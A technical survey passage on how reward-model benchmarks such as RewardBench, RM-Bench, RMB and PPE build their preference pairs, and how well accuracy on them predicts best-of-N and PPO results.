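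Wen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how hard each method optimises. PPO pushes the policy towards responses that the gold model ranks highly, so the proxy needs to be right about those. They argue that best-of-N optimises less strongly, so the proxy's agreement with the gold model on middling responses is more informative.

The second half of this argument is hard to reconcile with the paper's own settings, because picking the best of 1,280 responses is strong selection. Under the earlier model of independent normal errors, the highest of 1,280 scores is on average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy is 75% accurate on random pairs, the selected response's true quality is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, or roughly the 99th percentile. At 60% accuracy, it is still near the 85th. Real errors fit this model less well, especially among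 the highest scores, but best-of-1,280 should rarely select a middling response unless the proxy is poor.

The claim that PPO goes further than best-of-N has better support. Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal proxy scores and found that PPO eventually reached a higher peak of gold reward. Gold reward fell after the peak, so a policy trained without a penalty can pass that point and begin to produce responses that rank lower under the gold model.

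Another explanation would fit the same results. Hundreds of the 1,280 candidates are poor, and the proxy could overrate any of them. A proxy that fails to separate poor responses from middling ones is therefore risky, even if the response it ranks highest is usually excellent. PPO soon stops producing most of the poor responses, so errors in scoring them matter less as training continues.

Repeating the bin analysis at several values of N could help decide between these accounts. If intensity is the explanation, the most useful pairs should move up the quality scale between best-of-4 and best-of-1,280. Wen and colleagues used a single N for the bins, so their finding about which pairs predict best is better supported than their explanation for it.

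### Test responses from the policy itself

If accuracy depends on the distribution of pairs, the obvious remedy is to test a preference model on responses from the policy it will optimise. In these experiments that policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team built test sets from its responses alone and compared them with sets from three other models and with the original RewardBench pairs, whose responses come from many models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome, and its spread over 64 draws of test responses.

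| Source of test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

For best-of-N, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the five. This is surprising because best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so the test matched the use as closely as possible. For PPO, they gave the highest correlation, 0.648, but this is within one spread of the figures for RewardBench and Qwen2-7B. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the optimised model may not be necessary, and that the rank of the responses matters more than their source.

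The PPO result is less certain. Averaging over 64 draws reduces the noise from the choice of test responses, but every draw uses the same ten preference models and the same PPO runs. The 0.484 in the appendix suggests that the PPO runs could shift these figures by more than the differences between sources. The test responses also came from the policy before training, so they matched the PPO policy's responses only at the start of training. The experiment also didn't hold margins equal across sources. If two random responses from Vicuna tend to differ more in quality than two from Llama, the comparison mixes the effect of the source with the effect of the margin.

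Changing the prompts had a clearer effect in some cases. The team split the benchmark into five categories and checked which category's accuracy best predicted the outcome in each. For best-of-N, accuracy on the same category was the best predictor in three of the five. The clearest example was mathematics, where accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with the outcome and no other category's accuracy had a correlation above 0.343. Under PPO this pattern mostly disappeared, and the correlation for mathematics was only 0.145. The team suggests that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training because they all update the same weights.

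A language model also rewrote a growing share of the test prompts. This made little difference for best-of-N, but the correlation for PPO fell steadily as the share grew.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward from training. The trends were similar with a different gold model, with different training prompts, and when a GPT model replaced the gold reward as the judge of the trained policies. This is evidence against using an unrelated benchmark, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the response source, because the benchmark's prompts also differ from the training prompts.

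### More responses or more prompts

A test builder with a limited budget can cover many prompts with two responses each or fewer prompts with more responses. Wen and colleagues first tried five responses per prompt without limiting the total. Five responses form ten pairs, and accuracy over all ten correlated at 0.656 with the best-of-N outcome, compared with 0.635 for a single pair per prompt. For PPO, the correlations were 0.671 and 0.642. These gains are small. The main benefit was a steadier result, with the spread between draws falling from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N.

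With five responses, a test can also compare whole rankings. The best ranking measure tested, a recent rank correlation called ξ, reached 0.677 for best-of-N and 0.688 for PPO. Calibration error, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with how often it is right, was almost useless, at 0.173 and 0.063.

When the team then held the total number of responses fixed, using more responses per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew and the correlation approached a ceiling. Some of the advantage comes from having more pairs to compare. A thousand responses make 500 pairs if each prompt has two responses, but 2,000 pairs if each prompt has five.

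But those extra pairs need labels. Sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons, so 200 prompts with five responses each need about 1,400, against 500 for the two-response design. For a fairer test, the researchers fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry rule. More responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, but when there were few comparisons, the benefit faded quickly as responses were added. PPO showed no significant advantage from more responses.

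The simpler message in the slides for the team's 2025 conference talk is that, with a fixed budget, more responses per prompt are more effective than more prompts. That is a fair summary of the tests with a fixed number of responses, but it is too strong for PPO when labels are the main expense. The distinction matters less where a program can label responses cheaply by checking their answers, as it often can in mathematics.

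### Fourteen public preference models

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used mathematics as their main case because a response's final answer is right or wrong, which gave them a true reward that didn't depend on any model. They also used the strongest of their preference models as a gold model, for comparison. Their proxies were 14 preference models that other groups had released, rather than ones they trained themselves. Nine score a whole response, and five score each step of a solution.

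For each model they sampled 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems and traced how true reward changed as best-of-N selection grew stronger. They fitted the curve from Gao's team to the results and defined a degree of overoptimisation:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

The curve f shows the true reward when selection uses the true reward, and g shows it when selection uses the preference model. The variable x measures the strength of selection, up to a maximum of k. A perfect preference model has a γ of 0. When the true reward was answer correctness and the policy was a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 across the 14 preference models.

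Models with a lower γ also did better in best-of-64 selection, as expected, since γ is calculated from a similar procedure. PPO provides better evidence that γ is useful, because γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring γ takes over 500,000 scored responses per model, so the team compared 16 sets of pairs that need fewer responses to see which best predicted it. The table shows seven of them, with r², the share of the variation in γ that the test score explains.

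| Chosen response | Rejected response | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| Human solution | One from a random model | 0.25 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.92 |
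| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 |

The first row follows the mathematics part of RewardBench. Its human solutions average only 219 tokens because people skip steps they can do in their heads. The GPT-4 solutions are much longer. A preference model can therefore score well by favouring short answers, even if it cannot check the mathematics.

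Accuracy on the first row's pairs can be badly misleading. One small model from the OpenAssistant project ranked 95% of them correctly, but only 20% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, with the rejected responses unchanged. In best-of-64 selection with the Mistral policy, this model picked a correct solution for only 26% of the problems, the worst result of the 14 models. The best model picked one for 56%, although it had ranked only 80% of the first row's pairs correctly.

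Based on the comparison, Kim and colleagues recommend that chosen and rejected responses differ as little as possible apart from correctness, that each prompt have several responses, and that those responses come from a variety of models. The same group's earlier benchmark project, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, also recommended closely matched solutions and one-to-many comparisons.

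The first recommendation is to remove differences in length, layout and style that let a model rank a pair correctly for the wrong reason. The recommendation is not to choose pairs with a narrow margin. Every pair in this experiment has the same margin, because a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

Rejected responses from a random mix of models gave a higher r² than rejected responses from a single model. With the rewritten human solutions as chosen responses, the mix gave an r² of 0.82, and a second random draw gave almost exactly the same figure. Single models gave between 0.50 and 0.75. Restyling one model's answers was a poor substitute for using different models. A design that restyled one correct and one incorrect GPT-4o answer as concise, detailed or formatted text reached only 0.41.

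The designs that best predicted γ weren't quite the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an instance of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ. They also note that requiring the correct response to beat every incorrect one suits best-of-N better than PPO, which depends more on a stable training signal than on a strict ranking.

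Both observations are plausible, but the PPO evidence for them is limited. Only ten of the preference models were used in PPO with the Mistral policy, and the resulting policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems. The best policy solved just 21 more problems than the worst, so small changes in a few runs could reorder the designs.

The team later applied its preferred test, which uses three correct and three incorrect responses from various models, to nine preference models in code and safety. In code, the test predicted the results of best-of-16 selection better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. In safety, its rank correlation with those results was above 0.6, although r² wasn't significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

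The two main studies seem to disagree about response sources because they tested different questions. Wen and colleagues, who play down where the responses come from, tested whether the policy's own responses have a special value. Kim and colleagues, who make the source one of their main recommendations, tested whether a mixture beats a single source. None of the models listed in Kim and colleagues' mathematics pool was one of their two policies, so their study provides little evidence about on-policy pairs. The studies agree where they overlap, since Wen and colleagues also found that the mixed RewardBench responses predicted best-of-N results better than any single source.

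### How much the simulated rivals have in common

The results disagree more sharply on RewardBench. Accuracy on its pairs explained about 57% of the variation in best-of-N results among the ten models with flipped labels, but accuracy on its mathematics pairs explained only 3% of the variation in γ among the 14 public models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers the whole benchmark and the second only mathematics. But the way the ten models came to differ is also a reason to expect a gap.

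Suppose 90% of judges would prefer one response to another. If an experimenter reverses 20% of the labels at random, that response still wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. The score gap that fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry rule shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0. Random flips therefore make a preference model less certain and add noise to what it learns, but they don't introduce a systematic bias, such as a preference for short answers or bullet points.

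Public preference models differ in their preferences because their developers chose different base models and training data. Ten models trained from the same base on the same pairs probably share most of their preferences. Since one of the ten always serves as the gold model, any bias they all share counts as part of the true reward, and the experiment can't show the harm done by a test set that rewards that bias. This could explain why RewardBench looked respectable in one study and nearly worthless in the other. Gao and colleagues had warned that simulated results might not carry over to real settings because preference models are correlated.

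The flips raise two further problems. In half of the 90 combinations, the gold model was trained on noisier labels than its proxy, so the "truth" was in a sense the worse model. Flips also shrink score gaps, so a model trained on noisier labels may train a policy more slowly, regardless of how it orders responses. This could explain some of the correlation between accuracy and PPO results.

The policy also started from the same Llama model as all ten preference models. Malik and colleagues found that sharing a lineage with the policy affects how well a preference model works in RLHF. That effect can't be measured in this experiment because all the models share one lineage.

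Wen and colleagues also varied preference models in other ways, though only with best-of-N. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data. In another, they trained the same model on different amounts of the data, from one-tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted outcomes much less well in the second test. They suggest that those models were too similar, which would also explain why validation loss didn't distinguish the five proxies that differed only in their random seeds.

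## How benchmark builders choose their pairs

RewardBench predicted results fairly well in one of those studies and badly in the other. It contains 23 sets of pairs, which differ in margin, in the kind of error and in who wrote the responses. To build such a set, a benchmark builder needs a response to each prompt that is definitely worse than another. They can take it from a weaker model, plant an error in a good response, sample one model until it makes a mistake, or have a judge rate many responses and pair them by rating. The method largely determines the margins. It also determines which shortcuts a preference model can use, meaning cues such as length that let it identify the chosen response without judging quality.

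Five benchmarks cover these methods. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) contains 2,985 pairs, most of them from existing evaluations. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) uses pairs in which one response is wrong and includes each response in three styles. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) has more than 18,000 pairs built from real users' prompts, along with lists that contain one better response and several worse ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) describes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines human votes with responses that a program can check. The fifth benchmark is RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025).

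| Benchmark | Source of rejected response | Who labels | Margin | Shortcut left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Weaker models, answers to altered prompts, buggy code | Earlier ratings and tests, with checks by hand | Mostly wide in chat, mixed elsewhere | Length in mathematics, style of the stronger model |
| RM-Bench | Mostly the model that wrote the chosen response | People, unit tests, reference answers | Often one error, but wide in safety | Refusals in safety |
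| RMB | Any of 14 models | GPT-4 | Capped at under 2.5 on a five-point scale | Length, GPT-4's tastes |
| PPE, votes | Another strong model | One user per pair | Uncontrolled | Length and layout that voters like |
| PPE, correctness | Another sample from the same model | Programs | Right against wrong | Length in code |
| RewardBench 2 | Natural and induced errors, answers to altered prompts | Judge models, programs, people | Varies by domain | Visible tampering, refusals |

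### Stronger and weaker writers

The easiest way to get a worse response is to use a weaker model. In one of RewardBench's chat sets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected ones. The responses came from AlpacaEval, a chat evaluation on which GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 98% and Alpaca 7B had 26%. Lambert and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, so most of the labels should be right. But a preference model could still pick the chosen responses by recognising the stronger model's style.

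For a second set they removed one such cue, length, by picking two models whose responses had nearly the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), though the responses in individual pairs could still differ in length. A third set, which they called hard, used models with closer win rates, 95% and 50%, but it wasn't reliably harder. The preference model Starling-RM-7B got 99% of the easy set right and 100% of the hard one. A win rate describes a model's responses in general, so it is a poor predictor of the margin in a particular pair.

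Thirteen of the 20 best open models scored at least 95% on the chat section, so their scores on it do little to distinguish them. This matches the earlier calculation for very wide pairs.

Another part of RewardBench comes closer to grading pairs by margin. Lambert and colleagues formed three sets of pairs using GPT-4's existing ratings, from 1 to 10, of responses to the prompts in MT-Bench, another chat evaluation. The table shows five models' accuracy on these sets and on Neighbor, a set in which the rejected response answers a closely related instruction instead of the one in the prompt.

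| Preference model | Rated 10 against 1 | 9 against 2–5 | 7–8 against 5–6 | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 86% | 68% |
| UltraRM-13B | 100% | 100% | 86% | 48% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96% | 95% | 92% | 31% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 96% | 92% | 78% | 31% |
| Tülu 2 13B (DPO) | 89% | 85% | 70% | 72% |

All five models did worst on the pairs with the closest ratings. That set has only 37 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.7 points and small differences between models mean little. Margin is a less likely explanation for the Neighbor results. The worse response in those pairs answers the wrong question, so a reader who checks it against the prompt would see a wide margin. Starling-RM-34B did best of the five on the narrow-margin pairs but got only 31% of the Neighbor pairs right, which is worse than guessing, so the kind of error mattered far more for this model than the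 size of the error.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Neighbor comes from LLMBar, a collection of pairs designed to fool language models that act as judges. For one of its other sets, GPT-4 wrote an instruction similar to the original, and the answer to the new instruction became the rejected response. This sounds almost the same as Neighbor, but Tülu 2 13B scored 72% on Neighbor and 25% on the GPT-4 version. Two ways of inducing the same sort of error can therefore give nearly opposite impressions of a model.

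RewardBench's programming pairs are more tightly matched. The chosen response is working code and the rejected one is a buggy version, often with only one or two tokens changed. There are 164 pairs in each of six programming languages. An early preference model from the OpenAssistant project got only one pair right (0.6%) in one language and all of them right in another. A model that couldn't detect the bugs would have got about 50% right, so some consistent feature of the pairs must have determined the result in the first language. Matching two responses closely removes differences in length and style, but any remaining difference can still have a consistent effect across the whole set.

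Frick and colleagues object to synthetic pairs because the builder's method determines what the errors look like. Perturbing a good response or altering the prompt to force an error produces errors that a preference model would rarely see in use.

For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sampled ordinary responses to users' questions as well as responses with induced errors, which a model had been told to make. GPT-4o sorted all the responses into accurate and inaccurate. The team then built versions of the test in which the rejected responses were all natural, all induced or a mixture. Preference models found the all-natural version hardest. This suggests that they are good at spotting induced errors, though the paper doesn't give the size of the gap.

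They also compared two ways of filling each set of four responses: drawing at random from all the models, or taking all four from one model. Neither was clearly harder, and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. They concluded that neither setting would unfairly favour particular preference models. The paper's wording ties the 0.85 most directly to the random and same-model versions, so it is weaker evidence about natural and induced errors. The final test mixes natural and induced errors because using only natural ones would have left too few items. The paper counts 213 natural and 269 induced completions.

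If the correlation does cover both comparisons, the choice of errors changes the difficulty of the test more than the ranking of the models. A correlation of 0.85 still leaves room for changes in rank. If scores on two versions follow a joint normal distribution, the geometric argument used earlier for accuracy gives the chance that two randomly chosen models swap places:

$$P(\text{swap}) = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

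With ρ = 0.85, this chance is about 18%. It is higher for two models with similar scores, which are the models a developer is most likely to be choosing between.

The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are compared, because benchmarks built in different ways agree on the very worst models but much less about the rest. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between scores on RewardBench 2 and accuracy on PPE's human votes, across 17 preference models. Three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences. Two of these came last on every benchmark in the comparison, though the third did about as well as the normal models on the human votes. Recalculating from the published scores without the three gives a correlation of about 0.46, at which two benchmarks would rank roughly one pair of models in three in opposite orders.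 The correlation with RM-Bench drops less, from 0.96 to about 0.78.

Results across the domains of RewardBench 2 fit the idea that induced errors are easier to detect. In the Focus domain, where the rejected responses answer slightly altered prompts, the 21 leading models in the paper's main table average 93%. They average 72% on mathematics and 47% on precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), both of which use natural errors. The tasks also differ, so the kind of error can't explain the whole gap. For Focus, the team verified only the method, not the individual responses.

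For the precise instructions, the team took all four responses in each set from the same model. Otherwise, a very good response that broke the rule might be paired with a poor one that followed it, and the right order would be unclear. They also removed the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the response worse. Both steps make the broken rule the main difference between responses in a set.

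Safety pairs often contain a more obvious cue, because one response refuses and the other complies. In RewardBench, the refusal is the right choice in 490 of 740 safety pairs, so a model that always preferred refusals would score 66%. The other 250 pairs, which have harmless prompts, can reveal this bias. One version of Qwen scored 93% on dangerous requests but 42% on harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. According to Malik and colleagues, each safety item in RewardBench 2 combines one refusal or partial refusal with three compliant responses. A model that always preferred refusals would score well on those items.

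### When style favours the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues give an example of how style can hide an error. The first response correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it says "entanglement". The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A preference model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error alone lowered the score by only 0.01, and the longer wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

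RM-Bench applies this idea to 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both chosen and rejected. In the chat domain, a long prompt full of examples got it to insert factual errors into its own good answers, and people checked that the errors were there. In mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong, so those errors occurred naturally. The safety pairs are less closely matched because an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful responses.

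GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Both responses have the same style in three of these, which the paper calls normal. The chosen response has the more elaborate style in another three, called easy, and the rejected response does in the remaining three, called hard.

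| Preference model | Easy: style favours the right answer | Normal: same style | Hard: style favours the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

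The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the result for leading models in general, but that is the score on the hard comparisons for one model, Skywork, which had the best average. Seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on the hard comparisons. Skywork got only 28% of the hard mathematics comparisons and 31% of the hard code comparisons right.

The earlier model of normal errors with a constant bias gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Skywork's normal score implies that an average error in a response lowers its score by about 0.67 standard deviations of the noise in the score gap. Skywork's easy and hard scores imply that a more elaborate style raises the score by about 0.66 standard deviations, so style and correctness had almost equal weight. The near-equality is partly luck, because this calculation treats all the domains as one population, which they aren't.

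The average isn't enough, as the last two rows of the table show. The averages for BTRM and SOLAR are a tenth of a point apart, but BTRM strongly favoured elaborate responses and SOLAR slightly favoured plain ones. A developer whose policy tends to pad its answers would have good reason to avoid BTRM.

These difficulty levels are unrelated to margin. In the original paper, only style changes from one level to the next, and the planted error is in the rejected response. *RightDiff* contradicts both points, saying that the levels control how subtly the error is introduced and that the error is in the stronger response.

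Margins vary between domains. Skywork averaged 96% on safety, where the choice is between a refusal and harmful instructions, and 55% on code. The team also plotted Nemotron's separate correctness and verbosity scores. Correct and incorrect responses formed distinct groups only in safety, and largely overlapped in mathematics and code.

The labels on the hard comparisons assume that correctness always outweighs completeness, which is sensible for a test of factual accuracy but less so for a test of what people like. In chat, the concise responses average 40 tokens and the rejected responses with Markdown average 489. Some users would prefer a full answer with one wrong detail to a correct answer of two sentences. Style also isn't perfectly controlled within a level. The detailed chat responses with errors are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a model that scores longer responses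 higher is at a slight disadvantage even when the styles match. In mathematics and code, the lengths are nearly equal.

Newer models still show the same weakness. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that six preference models trained with a method called Margin BT scored 81% to 91% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and 32% to 41% on its hard ones. *RightDiff* used both RewardBench and RM-Bench in late 2026.

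### Many samples from one model

In real use, a preference model usually compares several responses from one policy, and PPE's correctness test copies this. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, answered each prompt 32 times, and programs marked every answer right or wrong. For the accuracy test, the team drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The errors are all natural, and a preference model can't find the right answer by recognising which model wrote it.

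They then removed prompts whose 32 answers were all right or all wrong, since these offer no pair to draw. They also dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, which left those with 4 to 28 right answers. They made an exception for benchmarks with very few answer options. They gave two reasons for these limits: some prompts were too easy, and some right answers were probably lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning.

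By removing prompts with very few right answers, this filter gets rid of some pairs whose answers differ less in quality than their scores suggest. A lucky guess backed by nonsense is hardly better than a wrong answer backed by nonsense, but the pair has the same margin as any other because the benchmark scores every right answer 1 and every wrong one 0. The filter doesn't change the margins on that scale.

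The filter can't remove every prompt that the model answers by guessing. With ten answer options, a model that guesses at random gets at least 4 of 32 right about 40% of the time, so the prompt stays in. With four options, it gets 8 right on average, and the filter would almost never remove the prompt.

The prompts excluded at the top of the range may matter more. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly 31 times out of 32. Best-of-32 sampling can fail only if the preference model gives its highest score to the one wrong answer. PPE's correctness test excludes such prompts, which pose the same danger as the earlier example of rare, worthless responses. It also excludes the opposite case, where a preference model has to find one right answer among 31 wrong ones. The results therefore describe prompts that a policy sometimes gets right, and are less informative about a strong policy that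 rarely fails.

Drawing five pairs from every prompt that survives the filter also changes how much each prompt counts. If 16 of a prompt's 32 answers are right, about 52% of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If 4 are right, only 23% do. The test gives both prompts equal weight, so the prompt with 4 right answers counts for more than twice as much, relative to the other, as it would with pairs drawn at random from all the answers.

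Frick and colleagues didn't match the lengths of the two answers, and their results show a weakness in the coding test. Their crude baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, scored 48% to 52% on four of the benchmarks but only 31% on coding. Reversing its choices would score about 69% on coding, ignoring ties. Only one of the 15 real preference models and judges in the table did better, at 74%. So a rule that involves no understanding of code could take second place. Sampling both answers from one model makes the errors realistic, but right and wrong answers can still differ systematically in length.

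The other half of PPE consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The 20 models were popular and strong, and the team favoured models that had been through RLHF because it expected their responses to be harder to judge. The team did not control how far apart the two responses in a pair were in quality. Each pair has one vote, so when the two responses are close in quality, the label may show little beyond one person's taste. To reduce this noise, the team also used each preference model to rank the 20 language models and compared the result with the human ranking, which averages over many votes.

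If voters like long or well-formatted answers, a preference model can score well by favouring length and layout. That is a flaw in a test of correctness, but a developer who wants to predict users' choices would want the model to reflect those preferences.

### A limit on the difference in ratings

Of the five benchmarks, only RMB explicitly limits margins throughout. Zhou and colleagues collected responses from 14 models that ranged from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five key features of a good response, then used them to rate every response on a five-point scale. The team paired responses with different ratings, but only if the ratings were less than 2.5 points apart. They balanced the numbers of pairs with larger and smaller differences and prioritized pairs whose responses came from different models.

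A rule like this excludes the pairs that almost any preference model would get right, but it also makes the labels less certain. When three people judged samples of pairs, they agreed with RMB's harmlessness labels 78% of the time and with RewardBench's labels 89% of the time. RewardBench's safety pairs mostly set a refusal against compliance, while RMB includes pairs where both responses are harmless and one is better, which removes the refusal cue but leads to more disputed labels.

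On helpfulness, people agreed with RMB's GPT-4 labels 75% of the time. Some of the disagreements must be the people's mistakes. If people and GPT-4 are equally reliable and make independent errors, each is right about 86% of the time, and a perfect preference model would also score about 86%. The best score on these pairs was 84%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so models may have had little room to improve even in 2024. A model that shared GPT-4's mistakes could score higher than a perfect one, which may help explain why GPT-4o came first overall.

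Each best-of-N list in RMB has a winner rated higher than at least two other responses, and a preference model passes only if it ranks the winner above all of them. Scores averaged 17.5% lower than on pairs and varied more between models. Part of the drop occurs because the model must get several comparisons right instead of one.

A limit of 2.5 still allows a mixture of margins, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate them. If every response has a rating, builders can do better by reporting accuracy at each difference in rating, as in the three MT-Bench sets. Newer benchmarks have tended to add other kinds of measurement. *RMGAP* reports the two kinds of accuracy described earlier and also measures whether a model keeps the same ranking when the wording changes, but none of these three measures distinguishes narrow pairs from wide ones.

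### Ties and disputed labels

Pairs in which neither response is better have the smallest margin, and most benchmarks leave them out. Frick and colleagues excluded tie votes when they calculated accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues didn't let their human judges declare a tie.

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 includes ties between right answers. Each of its 102 prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has many right answers and many wrong ones. The first test is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the spread of scores among the right answers. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the first test makes up 60% of the grade and the second 40%.

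Suppose a preference model scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "blue" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5. It passes the first test because "brown" scores lowest. It would also get every ordinary pair right, but it fails the second test because "blue" beats "brown" by only 0.5, while "red" beats "blue" by 1.0.

The second test gets stricter as the number of right answers grows. With purely random variation, the expected spread of seven scores is about 2.4 times the spread of two. A prompt with seven right answers therefore requires a much larger gap than a prompt with two, even if the preference model's errors are the same size. The test also assumes that the right answers are equally good, which is a safer assumption for colours than for most real requests.

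*Discretizing Reward Models* scores the same data differently. It treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than 10% of the spread within a batch, then checks separately whether the model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones and whether it treats equally good answers as equal. Grouping nearby scores improved the average of these two measures for every preference model tested. The best tolerance depends on how training uses the scores, because a tolerance that hides arbitrary preferences can also hide small real ones.

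In a disputed pair, unlike a tie, one response may really be better even though the judges disagree. Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to build sets of four factuality responses, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate response in each set. They discarded the sets where the two judges disagreed, about 30% of the total.

The case for dropping such items is that a wrong label penalises the better preference model. Lambert and colleagues told their checkers that fewer samples were better than contradictory data, but also not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since skipping hard pairs would make the test artificially easy.

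A simplified example shows how both concerns can be valid. Suppose half the pairs are easy, and two judges each label them correctly 95% of the time. The other half are hard, and each judge is right 60% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, they disagree on 29% of the pairs. Dropping those pairs raises the share of correct labels among the hard pairs from 60% to 69%, but it also cuts the hard pairs from 50% of the test to 36%. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as similar language models may, the labels improve less.

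Zhou and colleagues tried giving disputed pairs less weight. Two large language models voted ten times each on every pair, and pairs with a clearer majority counted for more. The weighting didn't make the benchmark better at predicting best-of-N results. The team suspects that the votes gave more weight to pairs that are easy for large models, but it didn't investigate further.

Filtering by the tested model's own confidence has a similar effect on the headline figure. In *WildReward* (2026), accuracy on RM-Bench's normal comparisons rose to 87% when the researchers kept only the half of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2. This was a fair test for their purpose, which was to study confidence. But choosing validation pairs this way would make any reasonably calibrated model look better, because it removes the comparisons the model is most likely to get wrong.

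A builder can avoid some of this by publishing the disputed pairs as a separate set, with each judge's label. Users could then check whether adding those pairs back changes which of two preference models ranks higher. If it does, more labels on those pairs would be worth paying for.

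## Who wrote the responses

Two benchmarks could rank preference models differently because different models wrote their responses, even if the benchmark builders agreed on every label and matched every margin. A preference model is built from a language model, and related models may have written some of the test responses.

### Scores for a model's own family

Earlier research had found that language models acting as judges favour their own text. Malik and colleagues checked whether preference models do the same. They reused 977 prompts from an early, unfiltered version of their benchmark's chat section and had eight language models respond to each one. They then scored the responses with preference models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama.

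Preference models score on different scales, so the team converted the scores to ranks. For each preference model, they ranked the eight responses to each prompt and averaged each writer's ranks across prompts. They then compared the average ranks that different preference models gave the same writer.

This comparison works even if some writers are better than others. Suppose Llama's responses have an average rank of 3.0 under Llama-based preference models and 3.6 under Qwen-based ones. Good writing would improve Llama's rank in both groups, so it can't explain the gap between them.

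In the actual test, each group ranked its own family's responses higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant. It remained when they separated the preference models by training data, although the data also had an effect. Models trained on the Tulu preference data ranked Tulu responses higher than models trained on the Skywork dataset did. The Tulu data includes responses from an early Tulu model, and the Tulu developers also used the data to train a later one.

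The test doesn't show whether Llama-based preference models overrate Llama's text or the other groups underrate it. A builder with trusted labels could find out by comparing a preference model's accuracy on two sets of pairs, one where its own model family wrote only the chosen responses and one where that family wrote only the rejected ones.

### When the source favours one contestant

Suppose, under the earlier model of normal errors, that this bias adds a bonus b to the score a preference model gives every response from its own family. At margin D, the preference model's accuracy is then Φ((D + b)/(s√2)) if its family wrote only the chosen response and Φ((D − b)/(s√2)) if its family wrote only the rejected one.

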